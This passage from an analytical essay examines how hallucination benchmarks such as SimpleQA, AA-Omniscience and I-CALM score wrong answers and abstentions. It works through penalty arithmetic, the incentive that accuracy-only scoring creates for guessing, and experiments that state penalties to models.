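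Wei and colleagues point out a flaw, which they credit to Adam Kalai. A model can always expect to raise its F-score by guessing if it is more than 50% sure of the answer. In fact the threshold is usually much lower. Replacing an abstention with an answer adds 1 to the denominator whether the answer is right or wrong, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is right. If D is the original denominator and p is the chance of being right, guessing raises the expected score when

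(2c + 2p)/(D + 1) > 2c/D.

This simplifies to p > c/D, which is half the current F-score. GPT-5-thinking-mini would gain by guessing whenever its chance of being right was above about 15%. A model with an F-score of 72% would need a chance above 36%. Under the F-score, a weak model needs less certainty than a strong one to gain by guessing, although a wrong answer from either does a user the same harm.

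The F-score can also hide large differences in error rates. In the results from Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 has an F-score of 28.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash has 28.2%, but Claude Opus 4 answered about 16% of the questions incorrectly and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 69%. The F-scores are close because Gemini 2.5 Flash also answered more questions correctly, 27.8% against 19.2%.

### More claims on PersonQA

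PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test of questions about people. The system card for o3 and o4-mini compares both models with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on PersonQA and SimpleQA.

| Model | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA hallucination rate | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

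OpenAI says o3 got these results because the model makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong. OpenAI adds that more research is needed to understand why. It was not surprised by o4-mini's weak results, because smaller models know less about the world.

The doubling of the PersonQA rate from 16% to 33% attracted a lot of press coverage. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines, and noted that OpenAI had apparently published no further details of the test. The headlines left out the 12-point rise in accuracy. Whether o3 is better or worse than o1 depends on how heavily we penalize the extra errors.

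If the PersonQA hallucination rate is a share of all questions, as it is for SimpleQA, o1 abstained on 37% and o3 on only 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones, so the two tie at a penalty of (0.59 − 0.47)/(0.33 − 0.16), or about 0.71, per wrong answer. (If the rate is a share of attempted questions, they tie at about 0.60.) This choice is closer than the one between GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, and reasonable users could disagree about it. But o4-mini is worse than both o1 and o3 at any penalty, because it got fewer questions right and more wrong on both tests.

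On SimpleQA, o3 gave 2 more correct answers than o1 and 7 more wrong ones, so the two models tie at a penalty of only about 0.29. A user who sets the penalty at 0.5 should therefore prefer o3 on PersonQA but, narrowly, o1 on SimpleQA. The scoring rule and the type of failure are the same in both cases, but o3's additional answers were more often right on PersonQA. Even with a fixed penalty, then, answering more questions can help a model on one set of questions and hurt it on another.

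### Does any single penalty suit everyone?

Wei and colleagues suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers to avoid the F-score's flaw, but they call the choice of penalty "somewhat arbitrary" and leave it to each user. The main objection to penalty scores is that the harm from a wrong answer varies between uses, so a leaderboard with a single penalty would impose its makers' view of that harm on every reader.

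The same objection applies to accuracy, because giving errors a penalty of zero is also a judgement about harm, and few users would make it. In OpenAI's example, a model raises its expected accuracy by guessing a stranger's birthday, though the guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

A better reply is to report scores over a range of penalties. This needs no new test, since accuracy and the error rate determine the score at every penalty. The next table gives these scores, in points per 100 questions, for six of the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested on SimpleQA Verified.

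| Model | L = 0 | L = 0.25 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 44.4 | 11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 40.0 | 7.2 | −80.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 10.5 | −41.3 | −179.5 |
| o4-mini | 23.0 | 4.6 | −50.5 | −197.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 15.1 | 2.9 | −29.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3 | 11.5 | −5.8 | −52.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first for almost any user. It leads all 13 models until the penalty L reaches about 1.3, and by then every model scores below zero. Other positions depend heavily on the penalty. As L rises from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4 moves up from ninth to fourth, while o4-mini falls from eighth to twelfth.

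Averaging a model's scores over several penalties still amounts to choosing one penalty, but makes the choice less visible. Each model's score falls in a straight line as the penalty L increases, so its average score over penalties of 1, 3 and 9 equals its score at a penalty of about 4.3. Publishing scores for the whole range of penalties, or just the accuracy and error rate, is more useful because readers can then apply their own penalty.

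These calculations assume that a model would give the same answers whatever the penalty. A model told the penalty might abstain more often, but to do so sensibly it would need a good estimate of its chance of being right. Wei and colleagues asked several models to state their confidence on SimpleQA questions. Higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy, but it was consistently too high. For one of the models, OpenAI's o1-preview, repeating the question gave a better estimate. When they asked it the same question 100 times, the share of responses that gave its most common answer roughly matched the chance that the answer was correct. So a model can have usable information about its own uncertainty even when its stated confidence is too high. Researchers have used SimpleQA to test whether four models act on such information when the question includes the penalty.

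## AA-Omniscience: three scores from one set of answers

Like SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience consists of short factual questions that a model has to answer from memory. Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025 and publishes three scores for each model: accuracy, a hallucination rate, and a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. On 1 November 2026, a different model led on each score.

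### Questions written by GPT-5

The first version of *AA-Omniscience* had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) picked fields that account for 44% of American wages because they wanted to test knowledge people use at work instead of trivia. One question is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case (the answer is Faulkner County).

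A program built on GPT-5 wrote the AA-Omniscience questions, whereas people wrote those in SimpleQA. The program takes facts from authoritative publications and turns them into questions with short, exact answers. It then revises or removes questions that are ambiguous or depend too much on one source. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and it removed a question about the day the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. Jackson and colleagues also ran the questions on models from many developers to make sure the set was difficult, so, as with SimpleQA, the error rate doesn't show how often a model is wrong in everyday use.

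Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's wording may suit other models in the GPT-5 family. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British.

The AA-Omniscience paper estimates when the answer to each question first became public. The questions were chosen to favour recent facts, but fewer than 2% were first answerable in 2025, so a model with an older training cutoff was at little disadvantage when the benchmark launched. The date doesn't show whether an answer is still right. Some questions name a year or a software version, which avoids this problem.

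### Four grades, three formulas

The model has no search tools and is told to give only the answer. It is also told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. Another language model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. A response stating that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

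The grading instructions are fairly lenient about hedging. In one example, a model answers that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This counts as not attempted, whereas SimpleQA counts hedged mistakes as incorrect. The examples are less consistent about numbers. If the key has 100 million, 100.2 million is correct, but if the key has 28 million, 28.1 million is only partially correct. The line between correct and partially correct therefore depends partly on the grading model.

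Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, and let N be their total. The three scores are:

accuracy = c/N

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i)/N

A partially correct answer has the same effect on all three scores as an abstention. This can lower the hallucination rate. A model with 40 correct answers, 10 partially correct, 30 incorrect and 20 abstentions has a rate of 30/60, or 50%. If the formula left out partially correct answers, the rate would be 30/50, or 60%.

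The hallucination rate is the error share of non-correct responses. If A is the accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, both written as fractions, the model answers H(1 − A) of all questions incorrectly, so

net score = 100 × [A − H(1 − A)].

Any two of the three scores therefore determine the third, apart from rounding. Calculating the error rate among attempts also requires the number of partial answers.

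### A less knowledgeable model ranks higher

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models for the launch. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied with xAI's Grok 4 for the highest accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had less than half their accuracy but the lowest hallucination rate. The first two rows of the table are published figures, and the others are calculated from them.

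| Measure | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39% | 16% |
| Hallucination rate | 81% | 26% |
| Error rate | 0.81 × 61 = 49% | 0.26 × 84 = 22% |
| Net score | 39 − 49 = −10 | 16 − 22 = −6 |
| Error rate among attempts (without partial answers) | 49 ÷ 88 = 56% | 22 ÷ 38 = 58% |

Haiku ranks above GPT-5 on net score although it knows far fewer of the answers. (Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement, gives Haiku's hallucination rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another. At 28%, its net score would be between −7 and −8, still above GPT-5's.)

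Haiku's lead depends on the size of the penalty for wrong answers. For every 100 questions, GPT-5 gave 23 more correct answers than Haiku and about 28 more wrong ones, so the two would tie if the penalty were about 0.83 points per wrong answer. The net score deducts 1 point, which puts Haiku narrowly ahead. Jackson and colleagues suggest a future version could deduct only half a point. GPT-5 would then score about 14 and Haiku about 5.

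The AA-Omniscience paper suggests the smaller penalty for wrong answers because a model that declined every question would score 0 and rank fourth. Only Claude 4.1 Opus (4.8), GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero. The paper adds that no model came close to declining everything, since the highest refusal rate was 58%. But with a penalty of 1 point, the other 33 models still scored no higher than they would have by declining every question.

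### What the hallucination rate leaves out

GPT-5's error rate is a little over twice Haiku's, although their hallucination rates of 81% and 26% make GPT-5 look about three times as likely to mislead someone. Haiku misleads people less often because it declines more questions. When the two models do answer, they are about equally likely to be wrong.

A user can't apply the hallucination rate to a particular answer, because the rate covers only questions the model failed to get right, and the user doesn't know whether this is one of them. The rate is also easy to misdescribe. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* defines it as the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts, which would make it 100% for every model that made a mistake.

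Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the rate as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have refused or admitted that it didn't know. This is close, but the denominator also includes questions that the model declined but could have answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its rate is 20/40, or 50%. If it also declines 20 of the questions it used to get right, its rate falls to 20/60, or 33%, though it still gives 20 wrong answers.

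The reverse can happen when a model learns more. Suppose a model learns the answers to 20 more questions, 16 it used to decline and 4 it used to get wrong.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 60 |
| Incorrect | 30 | 26 |
| Abstained | 30 | 14 |
| Hallucination rate | 30 ÷ 60 = 50% | 26 ÷ 40 = 65% |
| Error rate among attempts | 30 ÷ 70 = 43% | 26 ÷ 86 = 30% |
| Net score | 10 | 34 |

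The model makes fewer false statements and its answers are more often right, yet its hallucination rate rises by 15 points because the denominator shrank by a larger proportion than the number of errors. More generally, if a model learns the answers to k questions, x of which it used to get wrong, its rate rises whenever x/k is less than its old rate. Here x/k is 4/20, or 20%, and the old rate was 50%.

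If x/k equals the old rate, learning leaves the rate unchanged. Something like this may have happened with Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released soon after the benchmark's launch. The Decoder reports that it raised the record for accuracy from 39% to 53%, but had the same hallucination rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was at most 39%, so it got more than half of all the questions wrong. Gemini 3 Pro got about 41% wrong. A user would have seen noticeably fewer false answers from the newer model, which the unchanged rate does not reflect.

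A higher hallucination rate can also reflect a real increase in wrong answers. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%, compared with 48% and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, released about a month earlier (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026)). Carbon answered about 5% of all questions wrongly, and Argon about 2%. If Carbon had made only as many errors as Argon, its hallucination rate would have been about 5%, so the smaller denominator explains little of the increase. Carbon gives about four extra correct answers for each extra wrong one. Most users would probably accept that trade, but someone who considers a wrong answer five times as bad as a right one is good would prefer Argon.

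The conditional denominator separates restraint from knowledge better than the plain error rate does. A model that knows more has fewer chances to be wrong, so its error rate can fall even if it is just as ready to guess. Jackson and colleagues found that among open-weight models, accuracy rose with size but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. The hallucination rate therefore seems to measure something other than size, though not necessarily a single property.

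### Version 1.1 and its three leaders

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026. The table shows four of the leading models on 1 November. The two figures marked "about" and the entire last column are calculated from published scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 | 5 |
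| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 48 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 46 | 22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 | 2 |

Carbon had the best net score, Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy and Argon the lowest hallucination rate. Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, but for every 100 questions Fable 5.1 gives 20 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones. If each wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, Argon would score about 42 and Fable 5.1 about 2. Someone who can easily check answers might well choose Fable 5.1, but Argon is the better choice otherwise.

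These standings predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon. By 18 November, those models held the top three places in Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index, according to the firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines the AA-Omniscience results differently, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and the complement of the hallucination rate (1 − H) a weight of 5%. Of the 15 points available, Carbon would earn about 10.3, Argon 9.6, Opus 5.5 9.0 and Fable 5.1 8.4. This weighting puts Argon ahead of Opus 5.5, although Opus 5.5 has the higher net score. A model that declines every question would earn a third of the points.

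### What changed when the easy questions went

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for models to be informative, along with the 600 it had published from the first version. It also added new questions and corrected ones that were ambiguous or wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that net scores fell by 2 points on average but that the median change was only 0.6, so a few models must have dropped much further than the rest.

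Removing easy questions lowers accuracy and usually the net score, but it does not change the hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. If a tester removes 10 of the questions it got right, the model's accuracy falls from 50% to 44% and its net score from 30 to 22. Its hallucination rate stays at 20/50, or 40%, because the denominator includes only questions the model got wrong or declined. Artificial Analysis rightly warns that lower scores in version 1.1 do not mean the models have got worse.

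But the hallucination rate did change for at least one model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon had an accuracy of 50%, a hallucination rate of 15% and a net score of 42 on the first version of the benchmark, and 48%, 4% and 46 on version 1.1. Removing questions that Argon had answered correctly cannot explain why its hallucination rate fell by almost three quarters.

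The new and corrected questions may have contributed, and so may Artificial Analysis's switch from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader. Errors in the old answer key would have added wrong answers even for a model that rarely makes mistakes, but correcting them should also have helped GPT-6 Astra, whose rate only went from 51% to 50%. Whatever the cause, a reader who saw only Argon's two hallucination rates might think Google had greatly improved the model between September and October.

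### Different leaders in different domains

In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model by its results in their own field.

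This is sensible advice when the differences are large, but the three leaders were close, with overall net scores between 0 and 5. Domains average 1,000 questions each, so a domain score for a model like Claude 4.1 Opus has a standard error of about 2.6 points due to chance in which questions the program wrote. Some of the changes at the top could therefore be chance. Grok 4 Fast's jump of nine places is harder to attribute to chance, though scores in the middle of a ranking can also be close together.

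If the differences are real, they count against the idea that a single trait determines how a model does on every question. They are weaker evidence that a model's tendency to hallucinate varies by domain, because a model could lead in law after training on more legal text and still be as ready to guess about law as about medicine. To tell whether a lead comes from knowing more or guessing less, a reader would need the accuracy and hallucination rate for each domain as well as the net score.

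### Why a correlation of 0.991 is not evidence of validity

Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private so that developers cannot train on them, and publishes a smaller set for anyone to use. When it released version 1.1, it compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and scores on the public questions were on average 0.2 points lower. A developer who runs the public questions can therefore expect a net score close to the one on the private questions.

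This agreement arises partly because Artificial Analysis calibrated the new public set to match the private set on accuracy, hallucination rate and overall performance. Jackson and colleagues had chosen the original public questions in a similar way. Including models of widely varying ability also raises a correlation, because strong models will beat weak ones on almost any sample of questions, even if the order among the best few changes.

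Even without these two effects, the correlation would show only that the test is consistent. Psychologists call this reliability, and a test can be reliable without being valid. The public and private questions come from the same process and use the same prompt, grader and formulas, so they share any systematic fault. If the wording favoured OpenAI's models, it would probably do so in both sets, and the correlation could be just as high.

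The same applies if the hallucination rate mostly reflects how a model responds to one sentence in the prompt, the statement that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A model strongly influenced by this sentence would decline many questions in both the public and private sets. Its scores on the two sets would be almost identical, but they might not predict how it responds to questions without that sentence, or to requests for the kind of summary Vectara tests.

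## Telling models the penalty: the open-rubric experiment

On SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, a penalty for wrong answers is applied only after the models have responded. Kalai and colleagues tested what happens when the penalty is stated in the question. Their article, published in *Nature* in 2026, also makes the best available case for treating hallucinations together. It traces them to one statistical problem and attributes their persistence to one incentive.

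Kalai and colleagues first set out the theory in a 2025 preprint from OpenAI. They use the word "hallucination" broadly. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Adam Kalai gave in March 2026, defines a hallucination as any false information that a language model outputs. That includes misconceptions, outdated answers and invented facts.

### Generating statements and judging them

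The theory starts with base models, which have learned to imitate text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. It divides plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. This assumption favors the model, because real training text contains mistakes, which should make the model's errors more frequent.

Now imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are random errors from E. The task is to mark each one valid or invalid. Any base model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. The rule is to mark a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem in the OpenAI preprint links the model's score on this test to the errors it generates:

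generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the training text that does.

The proof is short. The classifier can make two kinds of mistake:

1. It accepts some errors. If it accepts k of them, the model gave each a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates these errors at least k/|E| of the time.
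2. It rejects some valid statements. If these make up a share r of the training text, then at least r − δ of the model's own output must also fall below the threshold. Valid statements can fill little of that space, because there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least r − δ − |V|/|E|, consists of errors.

Adding the two gives a generative error rate of at least k/|E| + r − |V|/|E| − δ. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake affects only half of the test, so the misclassification rate is half of k/|E| + r.

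Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of the statements, δ is 2%, and |V|/|E| is 0.5%. That ratio is roughly right for birthdays, which have two valid answers, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. The model must then generate errors at least 17.5% of the time. If it has no information about the birthdays, it misclassifies about half the statements, and the bound approaches 100%.

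Without the correction terms, the theorem would be false. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is very large because its output looks nothing like the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because if a base model put too much or too little of its output above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its fit to the training text.

Further training can change this. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The preprint therefore concludes that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise abstained.

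### Facts that appear once

Some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model has to have seen it. For such facts the preprint gives a second bound, which depends on the singleton rate s, the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

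generative error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any of the questions.

If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, before corrections. The correction for sample size lowers this bound by nearly 12 points with a million examples and by about 1.5 points with 100 million. After every correction except subtracting δ, the bound is less than 8% in the first case and about 18% in the second.

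The singletons are used to estimate how much the model has never seen, not how much it forgets after seeing it once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species recorded only once, about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of new species. Similarly, many singletons in the training data imply that the answers to many questions are missing from it. A calibrated base model answers those questions about as often as the training text answers questions of that kind, so it has to guess the missing answers.

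The bound is also close to the best possible, because a calibrated learning method described in the preprint has an error rate at most slightly above the singleton rate when N is large.

### Different causes under one inequality

Other errors occur because the model represents a pattern badly, even though the pattern is simple. The preprint's example is a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", the next words should be "her mind". If the sentence starts with "He", they should be "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so it makes the same prediction for each. If the two prompts are equally common and these are the only possible endings, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

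Counting letters is a more recent case. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out first and reliably gets 1.

Spelling the word out helps with letter counting and adding birthdays to the training data helps with birthday questions, but neither remedy fixes the other error. The preprint lists further causes, including questions whose answers are too hard to compute, questions unlike the training data, and falsehoods in the training text. Those falsehoods produce the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests, and they fall outside the theorem's assumption that all the training text is valid.

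The shared inequality is compatible with a single trait behind all hallucinations, but it doesn't predict one. The theorem holds for any set of errors, including spelling mistakes, which language models seldom make. The same formula covers spelling and birthdays, but a model that spells well may still not know birthdays. Similarly, the same model can have a high misclassification rate for one kind of hallucination and a low rate for another.

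### The incentive to guess

The second half of the argument, that scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing, is a better candidate for a common cause. A developer who selects models by accuracy alone will tend to select models that guess, and those models could then guess on questions of every kind.

The survey of ten evaluations shows that the incentive to guess exists. Nine of them, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench, mark responses right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10, and even there "I don't know" may score lower than a flawed answer. The survey doesn't measure how much of the guessing in today's models comes from this incentive. That would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

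Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to state the penalty, because they think another specialised hallucination test would have little influence beside the many that reward guessing. The preprint's suggested instruction gives the model a confidence threshold as well as the points for each outcome. (It lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

A model that is told the penalty can adapt to it, so one model could in principle rank first at every penalty.

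### Four models, four penalties

The experiment used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the experiment's code, the models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers with SimpleQA's grading prompt.

Kalai and colleagues tested each model under two conditions. In the closed condition, the prompt contained only the question, and they scored the same answers with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. In the open condition, the prompt also stated the scoring rule, so the model answered the questions again for each penalty.

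They also tried to reduce errors with a simple method. They asked for two answers and replaced them with "I don't know" if they disagreed. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time and otherwise picks at random among five wrong answers, each with a probability of 10%. Two answers will both be right 25% of the time and will agree on a wrong one 5% of the time (5 × 0.1²). They will disagree the other 70% of the time, and the model will abstain.

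With no penalty, the check halves the expected score in this example, from 0.50 to 0.25. With a penalty of 1, it raises the score from 0 to 0.20, and with a penalty of 3, the score rises from −1.00 to 0.10. Two answers can't both be right more often than either one is, so the check never raises accuracy, and a test that reports only accuracy will always make it look useless or harmful.

The table shows Claude Opus 4.5's scores with single answers. The first three are published, and the last two can be calculated from the first two because the closed condition rescores a single set of answers.

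| Scoring rule | Claude Opus 4.5, points per question | Rank among the four models |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty (accuracy) | 0.37 | 4th |
| Penalty of 1, unstated | 0.07 | 2nd |
| Penalty of 1, stated | 0.14 | 4th |
| Penalty of 3, unstated | about −0.5 | 1st or 2nd |
| Penalty of 9, unstated | about −2.3 | 1st or 2nd |

An accuracy of 0.37 and a net score of 0.07 imply that Claude answered about 30% of the questions wrongly and abstained on the remaining 33%. Claude overtook two models when the unstated penalty rose from 0 to 1. Both had more correct answers than Claude but also more wrong ones, so they stay behind it at every higher penalty.

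When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points and the models weren't told, at least three of the four scored below zero, so they would have done better by refusing every question. The closed condition is partly responsible, because a model that isn't told a wrong answer loses 9 points can't adjust how cautiously it answers to suit that penalty.

### Why Claude fell back to last place

Claude's score doubled from 0.07 to 0.14 when the penalty was stated, but Claude fell to last place. The two models that had scored below it must each have gained more than 0.07.

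A likely reason is that Claude had less room to improve, since it was already abstaining on a third of the questions without being told to. A model that answers nearly everything can gain a lot from an instruction to hold back, if it can tell which of its answers are doubtful. If so, Claude came second in the closed condition because it was cautious by default, and it lost that advantage when the stated penalty made the other models cautious too.

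Claude could still have gained much more, since it would have scored 0.37 at any penalty if it had withheld all its wrong answers and none of its right ones. The published scores don't show how it gained the 0.07. Over 100 questions, it could have done so by withholding 7 more wrong answers, or by withholding 14 more answers of which a quarter were right.

Kalai and colleagues warn that the experiment was not a controlled comparison of models. *Reproducing the experiments* lists a cost of $154 for Claude's answers and $950 for Grok 4's. Developers charge different prices, but a gap that wide suggests that the models also did very different amounts of reasoning before answering. The change in each model's score is better evidence than the ranking of the four models. At least three of them scored higher when they were told about a penalty of 1 than when the same penalty was applied without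 telling them.

### Users rarely state a threshold

One could object that people don't tell chatbots the penalty for a wrong answer. Someone who asks about a drug dose does not add that a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model is careful only when the prompt states the penalty, its open-rubric score will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

The preprint's partial answer is that stating the penalty makes the marking objective even if the number is arbitrary, as when exams with negative marking print the rule on the paper. No single penalty suits every use, and without a stated rule developers would argue over which one was fair.

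That is a reason to consider the open rubric a fair test, but not to treat its results as a forecast of everyday errors. The closed condition is a better guide to ordinary chat because it measures the model's default behaviour. The open condition is more useful to a company building a product on top of a model, which can write a threshold into the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation and needs to know whether the model will respond to it. Testers therefore have good reason to publish both results.

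### Announcing a reward for abstaining

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, ran a second test of announced scoring rules. Their prompt tells the model that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. It also asks the model to state its confidence along with its answer, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

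After each abstention, they made the model give its best guess. These guesses show whether the withheld answers would have been wrong, which the open-rubric scores above cannot show. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and gave 81% of those that would have been right.

The table compares three prompts on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure people and things. The net scores, in points per 100 questions, are calculated from the other two columns and exclude the announced reward for abstaining.

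| Model and prompt | Questions answered | Error rate among attempts | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, question only | 97.0% | 53.3% | −6 |
| GPT-5 mini, told it may abstain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 16 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, question only | 99.9% | 44.4% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told it may abstain | 70.4% | 32.5% | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 25 |
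| Llama 3 8B, question only | 96.3% | 68.3% | −35 |
| Llama 3 8B, told it may abstain | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | −1 |

Both kinds of instruction greatly reduced the error rate among attempts. The models still answered more questions with I-CALM than with the plain instruction. Llama 3 8B, told simply to say "I don't know" when uncertain, did so almost every time. But for each of the three models, the two prompts had about the same net score.

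Under the payoffs announced in the prompt, every model earned less with I-CALM than the 0.40 points per question it would have earned by always abstaining. Counting 0.4 points for each abstention, GPT-5 mini earned 0.34 points per question, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.37 and Llama 3 8B 0.21. Zong and colleagues use the payoffs only to influence behaviour and don't claim that models maximise the expected payoff. Still, a model that accurately estimated its chance of being right and acted on the announced rule would have earned at least 0.40.

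### Does the size of the penalty matter?

Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini. If a correct answer gains α points, a wrong one loses β and an abstention gains γ, answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being right is above (γ + β)/(α + β). The table compares this threshold with what the model did. The shares of questions answered are calculated from the other published figures.

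| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Confidence needed to answer | Questions answered | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | about 69% | 41.8% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | about 75% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | about 69% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never worth answering | about 43% | 28.5% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 points made almost no difference to GPT-5 mini's behaviour. It still answered about 69% of the questions and got more than two in five of those wrong, so at the higher penalty it averaged about −29 points per question. When the reward for abstaining was raised to 40 points, it answered fewer questions, but it still answered 43% of them even though no answer could earn more than 1 point.

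A reward for abstaining can be rewritten as a penalty for errors, and the payoffs in the first row are equivalent to a penalty of 2.33 with no reward. GPT-5 mini responded differently to the two versions. It abstained more when told of a penalty of 1 than when there was none, but increasing the penalty further had little effect.

This does not contradict the open-rubric results, where a stated penalty of 1 helped at least three models, because the models and questions were different. The wording may matter too. The preprint's instruction includes the confidence threshold, whereas Zong and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the payoffs and left it to work out when answering was worthwhile.

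### A separate ability?

A model can recognise doubtful answers without adjusting to a stated penalty. GPT-5 mini was much better than chance at choosing which answers to withhold, yet it barely moved its threshold for answering when the penalty grew a hundredfold.

However, models respond to the rest of the prompt as well as to the scores. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions with the full prompt, 76% when Zong and colleagues removed the payoffs, and 68% when they removed the five principles but kept the payoffs. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, adding the principles improved the choice of which answers to withhold more than adding the reward for abstaining did. Part of what looks like weighing a penalty may be a more general reaction to being told to take care.

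It is harder to say whether models differ in their ability to adjust to a penalty, independently of what they know. The gain from closed to open scores is a poor measure of this ability, because a model that guesses at everything has the most to gain. A better method would be to have each model answer every question and state its confidence, then calculate the highest score it could have earned at each penalty by answering only above a certain confidence threshold. The gap between that score and its actual score under the open rubric would reflect how well it set its threshold, with its knowledge and its ability to recognise doubtful answers held fixed. The two-stage procedure in I-CALM already collects most of the data needed for this.

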